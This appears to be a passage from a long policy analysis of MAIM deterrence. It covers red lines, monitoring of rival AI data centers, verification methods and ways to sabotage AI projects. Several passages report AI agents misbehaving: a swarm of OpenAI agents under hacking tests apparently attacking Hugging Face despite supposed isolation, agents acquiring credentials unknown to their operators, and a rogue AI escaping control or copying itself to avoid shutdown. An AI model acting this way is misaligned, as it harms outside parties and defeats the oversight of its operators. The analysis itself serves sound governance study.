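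Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true, and he advises a country in the lead not to oversell the technology's military potential. Publicizing MAIM comes close to overselling it, because the threat makes sense only to a government that thinks superintelligence could let its owner dominate everyone else.

### An earlier red line

Abecassis agrees with the proponents that states can't be expected to sit by while a rival builds superintelligence, but he thinks their plan would have those states act too late. He wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI. In it he tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work:

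1. The state can't do what its rival fears without crossing the red line.
2. The rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is believably willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the state would gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the first three, which concern the red line, to be MAIM's main failing. A recursion is a poor red line because it is so close to the danger. A company might run thousands of AI programmers for ordinary commercial reasons and then set them to work on AI research, which might produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. He doubts that a foreign government could notice and respond in time.

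There is also no obvious point at which AI-assisted research becomes a recursion. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's research 20 percent faster one season, 30 percent faster the next, then 50 percent, then twice as fast. No single step would seem to justify a war. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis compares it to how an aggressor might make small gains in Ukraine or around Taiwan without clearly crossing a line.

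Moving the line back slightly, to the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, doesn't solve the problem. AI tends to improve at many things together, so a company that wants only a better programming assistant will probably also get a system that is better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding new abilities in finished models through further training and software that helps them carry out long tasks. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks relying on threats to obtain them is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a threat is justified.

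He also doubts the fourth and fifth conditions. He expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, and he questions whether a government would order an open attack. The escalation ladder might help with the second problem, because a state could show its determination through smaller attacks first.

The sixth condition fails because success is worth so much. If superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, and a rival's could bring subjugation or death, the prospect of a delay will deter few governments. The state above that has 2 left to spend would stop only if it feared a further loss of more than about 8, ignoring any other use for its chips. If success were worth 1,000 to it instead of 100, that loss would have to exceed 103. A penalty that large would probably have to fall on something other than AI, which means relying on punishment, and Abecassis regards that as far more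 dangerous than denial.

He leaves the seventh condition open. Leaders often refuse gambles that look good on average, which helps MAIM because a project that a rival will probably sabotage is a gamble. But leaders who expect ruin if they do nothing may take risks they would normally avoid. Private companies also do most of the work, and a government may let them continue for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

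Abecassis would therefore draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. He wants to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in TIME in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Factories and data centers are easier to watch, and to describe in a warning, than a change in what a laboratory does with its software. A state also can't build a large AI project of the present kind without them. A state that has only begun to collect chips is still far from superintelligence, so its rivals have time to protest and negotiate, and to try again if sabotage delays the project by only a few months. The earlier line therefore helps most with the first four conditions.

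The earlier line makes the fifth condition harder to meet. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people currently see training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. A government would find it especially hard to justify attacking a data center that had done nothing unusual. The earlier line also weakens the proponents' answer to RAND about what a state loses by complying, because a state that gives up its chips has no ordinary AI business to fall back on. Abecassis acknowledges that his approach would delay some of the benefits of AI, and he wants threats combined with credible assurances and a share of those benefits. He also asks why governments aren't already threatening sabotage to stop AI progress, but leaves the question for later research. That question is a problem for his plan, which needs governments to make such threats earlier than MAIM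 does.

Hendrycks and Khoja are closer to Abecassis than to the RAND analysts, since they would accept earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be very fast. Their main objection to a voluntary moratorium also does not apply to his plan, which is backed by force. However, the proponents want countries to keep developing AI and stop short of a recursion, and Abecassis doubts that anybody could reliably enforce a stop at that point.

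### Defying the threat

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear retaliation nearly certain, and find that the AI case clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The AI case |
|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a weapon | Missing. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual. |
| Clear sight of an attack on its way | Missing. A project could be secret, and outsiders may misjudge an open one. |
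| Clear attribution | Missing. An AI could imitate another country's methods. |
| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what future AI attacks could do. |
| Retaliation that almost always succeeds | Uncertain. The owner can rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere. |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain. An advanced AI might escape its owner. |
| Mutual understanding of the situation | Missing so far. Governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles. |

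Some of these differences matter less than others. A defender of the paper replied in the comments that the entries on attribution and surviving retaliation seem to describe AIs attacking countries, while MAIM is about countries attacking AI projects. A missile strike on a data center would be easy to trace, and a country whose project has just been hit could still sabotage someone else's.

Nuclear powers can live with each other's arsenals partly because a warhead can sit in a silo for decades. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, it can't be safely stored like a warhead, so rivals have to prevent it from being built.

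Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China would carry out its threat of sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The proponents use such threats to show that a vague red line can deter. But the same threat protects American data centers, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

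This leads to the option of defiance, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to learn how far the projects had got or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney say that this is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible, whereas accepting MAIM could lock in the present balance of power and lose a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. They add that a president who negotiated under threat might look weak at home, though fear of war could equally push a president into a settlement that the country shouldn't accept.

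The formula shows why a state might harden its project and threaten retaliation. For the state that has spent nothing, racing was worth slightly less than zero. If hardening raises the project's cost from 10 to 15 but cuts the chance that sabotage works from 90 to 50 percent, and the threat of retaliation cuts the chance that the rival acts from 90 to 60 percent, racing becomes worth 20.

Those figures depend on the rival waiting while the defenses go up. If China expects sabotage to work half as often in two years, it has a reason to try now. Secrecy adds to the danger, because a government that can't tell how advanced a project is may assume the worst. Hardening would also have to prevent theft. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and a stolen model would wipe out much of the lead the United States had taken these risks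 to protect.

The threat of retaliation also has limits. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter a large attack on US AI infrastructure. But below some uncertain threshold, an attack would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with any threat. Threatening retaliation would therefore work better against missile strikes than against the covert interference that begins MAIM's escalation ladder. The commenter who defended the paper calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing.

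Defiance and resilience would both involve fortifying data centers. The RAND analysts would accompany the construction with promises and some openness, while a defiant government would accompany it with secrecy and threats. A Chinese analyst looking at satellite photographs of a new underground data center might not be able to tell which policy was behind it.

The three positions deny different premises, and the proponents have an answer to each objection, though not always a complete one.

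| Position | Premise it denies | The proponents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Vulnerability: there are too many targets for the threat to be credible, and complying costs about as much as suffering sabotage. | States can improve their cyberattacks and escalate in steps. A state that avoids a recursion can still do less dangerous research. |
| Resilience | Visibility: nobody can identify the moment of danger, so the standoff would be hair-trigger. | The race frightens rivals with or without MAIM. Escalation ladders and inspections would make it more orderly. |
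| Resilience | Small leads: Mazarr wants the two countries to stay close, but denies that either could suddenly gain an absolute advantage. | A recursion could turn a gap of months into one that nobody can close. |
| Earlier red line | Visibility and moderate takeoff speed: a recursion is hard to detect and might be over too soon. | A recursion is a specific activity and would probably take months to years. If it were faster, states could set earlier red lines and inspect. |
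| Earlier red line | Vulnerability: sabotage only delays a project. | Delay is useful in itself, since MAIM has to hold only until states can verify an agreement. |
| Defiance | Visibility and vulnerability: a determined state can conceal and harden its projects. | Hardening reveals a state's intentions and justifies tougher action. Rivals could threaten to attack a large underground data center before it is finished. |

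## Can a state see how far a rival has got?

Mazarr, Abecassis, and Wildeford and Delaney disagree about what to do, but all of them doubt that one government could watch another's AI projects closely enough to act on what it saw. A government can fairly easily find out where its rival's large computing sites are. It is harder to tell what those sites are running, harder still to judge how capable the resulting systems are, and hardest to know whether AIs have begun doing AI research without human help. MAIM depends most on knowing the last of these, because Hendrycks and Khoja propose this recursion as the red line.

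Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, sees four obstacles to tracking a rival's AI development. The things an intelligence agency can count are poor guides to progress, AI may advance faster than anyone can observe, the work goes on in too many places to monitor, and the spying itself could provoke a confrontation. He thinks MAIM could still work, but only if governments deal with these problems first.

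### Finding the data centers

Large AI data centers are hard to hide from anyone who knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures them with commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Warehouses can look similar, but a data center also has cooling equipment around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and usually an electrical substation nearby.

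Analysts can also estimate the size of a site from its cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. At one Google building in Omaha, they estimated about 210 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Analysts then infer the type and number of chips from what the owner could have bought at the time. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

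Epoch AI judges that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it sometimes makes bigger mistakes. When its analysts misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was running. Colored blurs in the satellite images showed that some of its cooling fans were turning. By August 2026 two more buildings were running, and the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of computing power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the usual margin of error applies, the true power is probably between about 120 and 240 megawatts. The site has only about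 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but any foreign government could have seen the land being cleared twenty months before the first building was running.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or tracking what goes on inside them. Images can also expose exaggerated claims. The builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, first promised to have it operating by the third quarter of 2025, but images from that November showed the roof still under construction.

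Counting a whole country's chips is much harder than measuring one site. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where China's computing power comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
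| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The low and high estimates for smuggling differ by about fourteen times the capacity of the Horinger site. News of one smuggling plot, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk says its figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten.

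Arnold is describing this difficulty when he says that development is too dispersed. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some spread over several sites, and more in Europe. Public trackers have grown quickly. Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and by September 2026 it had 86 sites around the world. But in late 2026 Epoch estimated that the database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss, and together they could hold many chips.

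A government planning to break an agreement would also hide its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, of the 20.2 million chips produced, investigators can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace most of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit for the largest secret cluster. The paper concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger has, would be difficult but not impossible. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an underwater data center of that size might be invisible once it was running, but satellites watching shipyards and the cable-laying fleet would be much more likely to catch its construction or maintenance.

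Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument on visibility, at least for now. They point out that building the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that visibility is probably high as long as training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to carry out inspections if AI comes to need fewer chips. Arnold replies that the tools for this do not exist and might arrive only after the dangerous stage has passed.

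### What the chips are doing

From above, a data center training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Steam over a cooling tower shows only that the computers are running. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, because developers rent computing power under secret contracts.

One case shows how much outsiders depend on people willing to disclose a company's plans. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources said DeepSeek would use the chips for inference, which means running finished models, and had no plans to train models on them. Satellites could not have confirmed how DeepSeek intended to use the chips, and the company could still decide to train models on them.

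Even if a state could reliably tell that a site does only inference, meaning that it runs finished models rather than training new ones, it might not know whether those models are developing their successor. Ten thousand copies of a model could be answering questions about recipes or designing AI experiments, and both would count as inference.

Leaks sometimes reveal more detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and training. It also examines whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claims. Analysts can check whether such claims are plausible given the known hardware, but a plausible claim can still be false.

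Espionage is the most direct way for a state to find out how far a rival has got. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an undisclosed flaw in workplace chat software or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that an American developer's servers may be inches from a Chinese tenant's in a shared data center.

The United States and China probably can't see each other's progress equally well. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. He expects the Americans to find infiltration much harder. If so, China might detect an American recursion when the United States would miss a Chinese one. American leaders might then have more reason than Chinese leaders to fear sabotage, and the restraint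 would no longer be mutual.

Arnold also worries that the spying would make relations worse. A spy who copies a laboratory's internal test results may copy its methods too, and the laboratory can't know which the spy came for. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is. Intelligence agencies would very likely spy on rivals' AI anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but MAIM also depends on the targets tolerating it. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of this spying from each other, and Arnold considers it an open question whether the United States and China would.

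### How capable the systems are

Even with a complete list of a rival's chips, a government couldn't be sure how capable the rival's AI was. Arnold thinks MAIM focuses too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers, when better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as its rivals assume, its 80,000 chips can do the work they would expect from 240,000.

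Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Its release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations claimed to be surprised, which suggested that the intelligence agencies hadn't given them proper warning.

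DeepSeek's R1 shows that analysts can badly misjudge how efficient a rival is. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide a dangerous system, because anyone could download R1 and test it, so the surprise did not last long. A government seeking a strategic monopoly would be far less open. But if the agencies were surprised by a company that publishes its models, they would presumably do worse against one that doesn't.

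Governments know as much as they do about rivals' progress mainly because developers publish so much. Many leading Chinese models are open to download, as R1 was. The big American developers mostly don't offer their models for download, but they sell access and publish test results and long safety reports, partly to show customers and investors how good their products are. An intelligence service can learn a lot from this material without recruiting spies.

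However, the tests are becoming less informative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". Even evaluators who can run the models themselves might therefore get much the same result for a model that could do a week's work and one that could do a month's.

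The strongest models may also never appear in public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. In early October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Foreign analysts thus learned something about both models, but a more secretive company could have revealed much less. Analysts can only test released models for themselves, and these may be months behind the developer's most advanced ones.

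### Whether AIs are doing the research

A laboratory could start a recursion in its existing buildings, on the same chips, with no obvious change in its electricity use. The change would be in who chose the experiments and who checked the results. An informant on the staff might notice that the researchers had stopped doing this themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest collecting information on what AI developers' scientists are working on. Developers' own figures on how much of their research AI does are of limited help, because the developers choose the definitions and do the measuring.

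OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that even an AI developer can be slow to notice what its own AIs are doing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that a swarm of its own AI agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

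OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find the likely culprit on its own computers. A foreign government would have had far less evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI was not watching for a recursion, and a developer that had started one deliberately would know about it. But Hugging Face knew it was under attack, whereas a recursion has no immediate victim to raise the alarm.

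Nine days would matter much more in a recursion that lasted two weeks than in one that lasted a year. Arnold fears a breakthrough so sudden that a laboratory could use it, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower process, and would rely on earlier red lines if they turned out to be wrong.

### How often an alarm would be right

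Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China is racing to superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design altogether. Some proposed warning signs could lead to the first mistake. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that treats longer delivery times for Chinese transformers and generators as a sign that China is quietly keeping them for itself, but the delays could just as well come from factories being busy during a worldwide construction boom.

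In an invented example, a government's intelligence agencies examine 1,000 cases in which a rival might have started a recursion, and in 50 of them it has. The agencies raise the alarm in 80 percent of those 50 cases, or 40, and mistakenly raise it in 10 percent of the other 950, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that had not crossed the red line, and it would still miss ten that had.

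The government might attack anyway. If it thinks missing a recursion would be four times as bad as attacking a project by mistake, and an attack would stop a real recursion, it should attack whenever it puts the chance of a recursion above 20 percent. A 30 percent chance would be enough, even though the government knows the alarm is probably false. The worse it believes a rival's superintelligence would be, the less evidence it needs.

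Reducing false alarms would make an alarm much more reliable than detecting more of the real recursions would. If the agencies cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent while still detecting 80 percent of recursions, an alarm would be right about 81 percent of the time. If they instead raised detection to 95 percent and left the false alarm rate at 10 percent, it would be right a third of the time. Spies who can rule out an innocent explanation are therefore more useful to the standoff than spies who gather more suspicious facts.

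Governments might well make these mistakes without MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. But the harm also depends on what a government has prepared to do after an alarm, and a government following MAIM would have prepared sabotage. The escalation ladder partly helps, because a government that doubts an alarm can start by demanding an inspection.

Suppose it does so every time, and the inspectors are no more accurate than the agencies but make their mistakes independently. They would confirm 32 of the 40 real recursions and wrongly confirm nine or ten of the 95 false alarms. A confirmed alarm would be right about 77 percent of the time. If the inspectors found nothing, the chance of a recursion would fall from 30 percent to under 9, well below the point at which the frightened government would attack. Inspections would prevent about 85 mistaken attacks, but they would also lead the government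 to miss eight more recursions.

The gain depends on the two checks being independent. The second check adds much less if the inspectors see only what their hosts have prepared for them, or if the inspectors and the agencies are both reacting to the same purchase of chips.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have suggested many ways to check whether a country is keeping an agreement on AI. The methods closest to practical use mostly concern buildings and chips. Methods that would show what the chips are doing are largely still proposals.

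| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Where large sites are and roughly how much power they can use | In public use, with some estimates checked against permits |
| Chip records | Who owns the chips, and where they are | Partial: *How to Catch a GPU* can trace most chips to an owner |
| Cameras and checks of building plans | Whether anyone has removed chips or built a hidden room | Familiar tools, but proposed for this purpose |
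| Secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures | Whether chips are doing what their owner declares | Proposed |
| Confidential inspection by AI | Whether code and commands obey the rules, without revealing them | Proposed, and dependent on better AI |

Aerial images have already revealed one developer breaking its commitments, though in a local dispute about pollution. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis data center, but pictures taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. This case shows that outside observers can find a violation and that the owner may respond, although counting turbines is much easier than establishing what software is running.

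*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several methods so that one can catch what another misses. Data centers already have security cameras, which could also show whether anyone was tampering with the chips. Inspectors could compare the buildings with their plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, to check for hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. Suppliers' records could point to secret data centers, which need many specialized parts besides chips. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could help even if a developer had split its work among many small sites.

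Some proposals would add equipment to a known data center to check what it is doing. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers how to stop a data center from secretly exchanging data with the outside. The defenses wouldn't have to block every leak. Smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters through a hidden connection limited to five kilobits a second would take more than three years, and the connection would be useless for the usual ways of training a model across several sites.

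Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors. The developer would have to trust the inspectors not to leak its secrets, and the rival would have to trust them to report truthfully, so the two countries would first need to agree on who builds them and how to test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as promising but under-explored, and says it depends on AI becoming both more capable and safer. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, and describe the work on verification since the original proposal as early but promising.

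A ban on recursion would be particularly hard to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that checking anything about every running copy of a model would probably require extensive access and tight security, because inspectors would need to be sure they had found all the copies. It might also require new chips, or secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures for existing ones. If governments need an agreement soon, they will have to rely mainly on simpler methods. They could make inspections easier to accept by building AI data centers away from military bases and ordinary data centers, so that inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

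## Can a state disable a rival's AI project?

Even if a state knows exactly what its rival is doing, it still has to stop the project. Damaging a site, halting a project and causing a useful delay are different outcomes, though people debating MAIM often treat them as the same. Suppose a missile destroys a building where a developer is training a model. If the developer has a second, idle building, it can load the latest saved copy of the model there and resume training within days, so the attack has damaged a site without halting the project. If there is no second building, work stops until the developer finds or builds one. That delay is useful if something important changes in the meantime, such as a rival catching up, but not if the only effect is that the developer finishes five months late.

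### How exposed the buildings are

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Much simpler weapons damaged three data centers in 2026, all run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel bombed Iran, Iranian drones hit two of them in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged the third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

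Centrum.cz, a Czech web portal, gives secondhand details from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, the strike put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected another five. If those numbers are right, the attack directly damaged only a small part of the equipment in a large data center. Amazon still couldn't use the rest until it had repaired the building and made it safe for staff to enter.

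The evidence of similar attacks in Russia is weaker. An article from the semi-official Iranian agency Mehr News, *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ؛ چالش تازه کشورهای حاشیه خلیج فارس*, describes satellite images that the analyst Brady Africk published in October 2026. They show roof damage and signs of repair at data centers in Vladimir and Kaluga linked to Yandex, a Russian technology company, but they can't show whether the computers inside ever stopped running.

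The obvious way to protect a data center is to bury it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but they don't show how they arrived at these figures. The Huawei site at Horinger took about twenty months to go from cleared land to its first running building, so by their estimate a buried equivalent would take between five and just over eight years. A single buried site could cost more than the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in total in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

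The developer would also have to guess how much computing power it would need by the time the underground site was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder than cooling a small facility, and that enlarging the site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction, and being underground would not protect the finished site from insiders or hackers.

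Even so, the UAE is considering underground data centers, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It is also considering dispersal, a cheaper form of hardening. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the government may turn a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of data centers across the country. Neither plan is final. But a state could try to protect its AI by spreading it across many sites instead of burying one large data center, and the burial estimate is of little use in judging what that would cost.

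### What Amazon lost and what its customers kept

Amazon had prepared for accidents by dividing its data centers into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three zones (Fortune, 2026). Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so that if one fails, the others can take over. In the UAE, the drones knocked out two of the three zones. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

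Amazon tried software workarounds that didn't need the buildings fully operational, but some services couldn't return until workers had repaired them (Business Standard, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March (The Nation, Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). In April a second Bahraini zone went down, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month Amazon still expected restoration to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

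In mid-September, Amazon gave up on recovering some customer data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain was more than the backup arrangements could withstand, and Amazon promised its next update on that region for early 2027.

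Most customers were working again long before then. In a statement that Haranas quotes, Amazon says most had re-established their operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Some customers lost data permanently because they had no copy elsewhere. Careem moved its systems overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz. The attack halted Amazon's local operations for more than six months but may have halted Careem's for only about a day.

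An AI developer could protect its models in the same way. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The extra data needed to resume training might fill several more drives. A developer can keep copies in three countries for less than the price of a car, so destroying the building where a model was trained is unlikely to destroy the model.

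Replacing the chips is harder. A company can move its payroll system to another region using a tiny share of that region's computers, but a developer whose training run filled a data center needs a whole new one. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Amazon's customers therefore probably recovered faster than a developer in the middle of a very large training run could. But a state that thought superintelligence was within reach could requisition chips from companies running chatbots and shopping sites, which few cloud customers could get a government to do for them.

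### Spoiling a training run

Covertly sabotaging a training run would leave the buildings intact, but in his essay for MIRI, Abecassis doubts that it would achieve much. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference long before the end and return to the last copy saved before it began. If a developer notices the tampering after three weeks, it loses about three weeks of training.

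The damage therefore depends on how long the tampering stays hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply, which is that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a mediocre result can look like bad luck. A developer who doesn't suspect sabotage won't go back to an earlier copy, and may spend months changing a sound design. But the attacker has to avoid obvious changes to stay hidden, which limits the damage from each attempt.

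### Cutting the power

Cutting off the electricity, a seemingly simpler way to stop an AI, would be "at best a weak backstop", according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. The paper considers an AI system that has escaped the control of the company running it, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly.

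Most of the obstacles to cutting off a rogue AI's power are legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere. Officials could eventually get a court order, but by then the system might have copied itself to other computers. A foreign saboteur wouldn't need a court order, so these legal obstacles give a government little protection against sabotage.

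The practical obstacles would affect a saboteur too. Colgan and colleagues note that on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The saboteur would also have to find the right computers. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites could do it, including smaller and less visible ones. A recursion would involve both kinds of work. The AIs doing the research could run in many modest buildings, while training their successor at full scale would probably still need large ones. An attack on the largest sites might therefore stop the next model from being trained but leave the existing AIs free to design a better one.

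Their paper is also relevant to the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. If Washington promised Beijing that it could shut down an American project on request, the promise would mean little until Congress gave someone the authority to carry it out.

Michael Vermeer of RAND is more optimistic about shutting down a single building, which he says "could be trivially easy". He is talking about physically pulling a plug, whereas Colgan and colleagues consider cases where the people with access to the plug can't or won't pull it. But the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, which quotes Vermeer, adds that stopping one company's AI usually wouldn't stop anyone else's. Many American laboratories are working on the most advanced models, so China could ruin the leading project and still face the second-best one, which might be only a few months behind.

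### Whether AI favors the hacker

Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because insiders and hackers could do enough damage. This view has some support. Arnold called laboratory security shockingly lax, and OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face. A developer that is slow to notice what its own agents are doing might also be slow to notice an intruder.

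Lax security helps a spy more than a saboteur, however, because a developer can usually restore a damaged model but can't take back a stolen one. Abecassis points out that a cyberattack meant to destroy AI chips is also unlikely to work everywhere, since the chips vary between sites and different organizations operate them. Owners who noticed the attack could also switch off the remaining machines before it reached them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

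AI could make such attacks easier. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in testing have acquired and used credentials and accounts that their operators didn't know about. An intruder with valid credentials can look like an ordinary employee.

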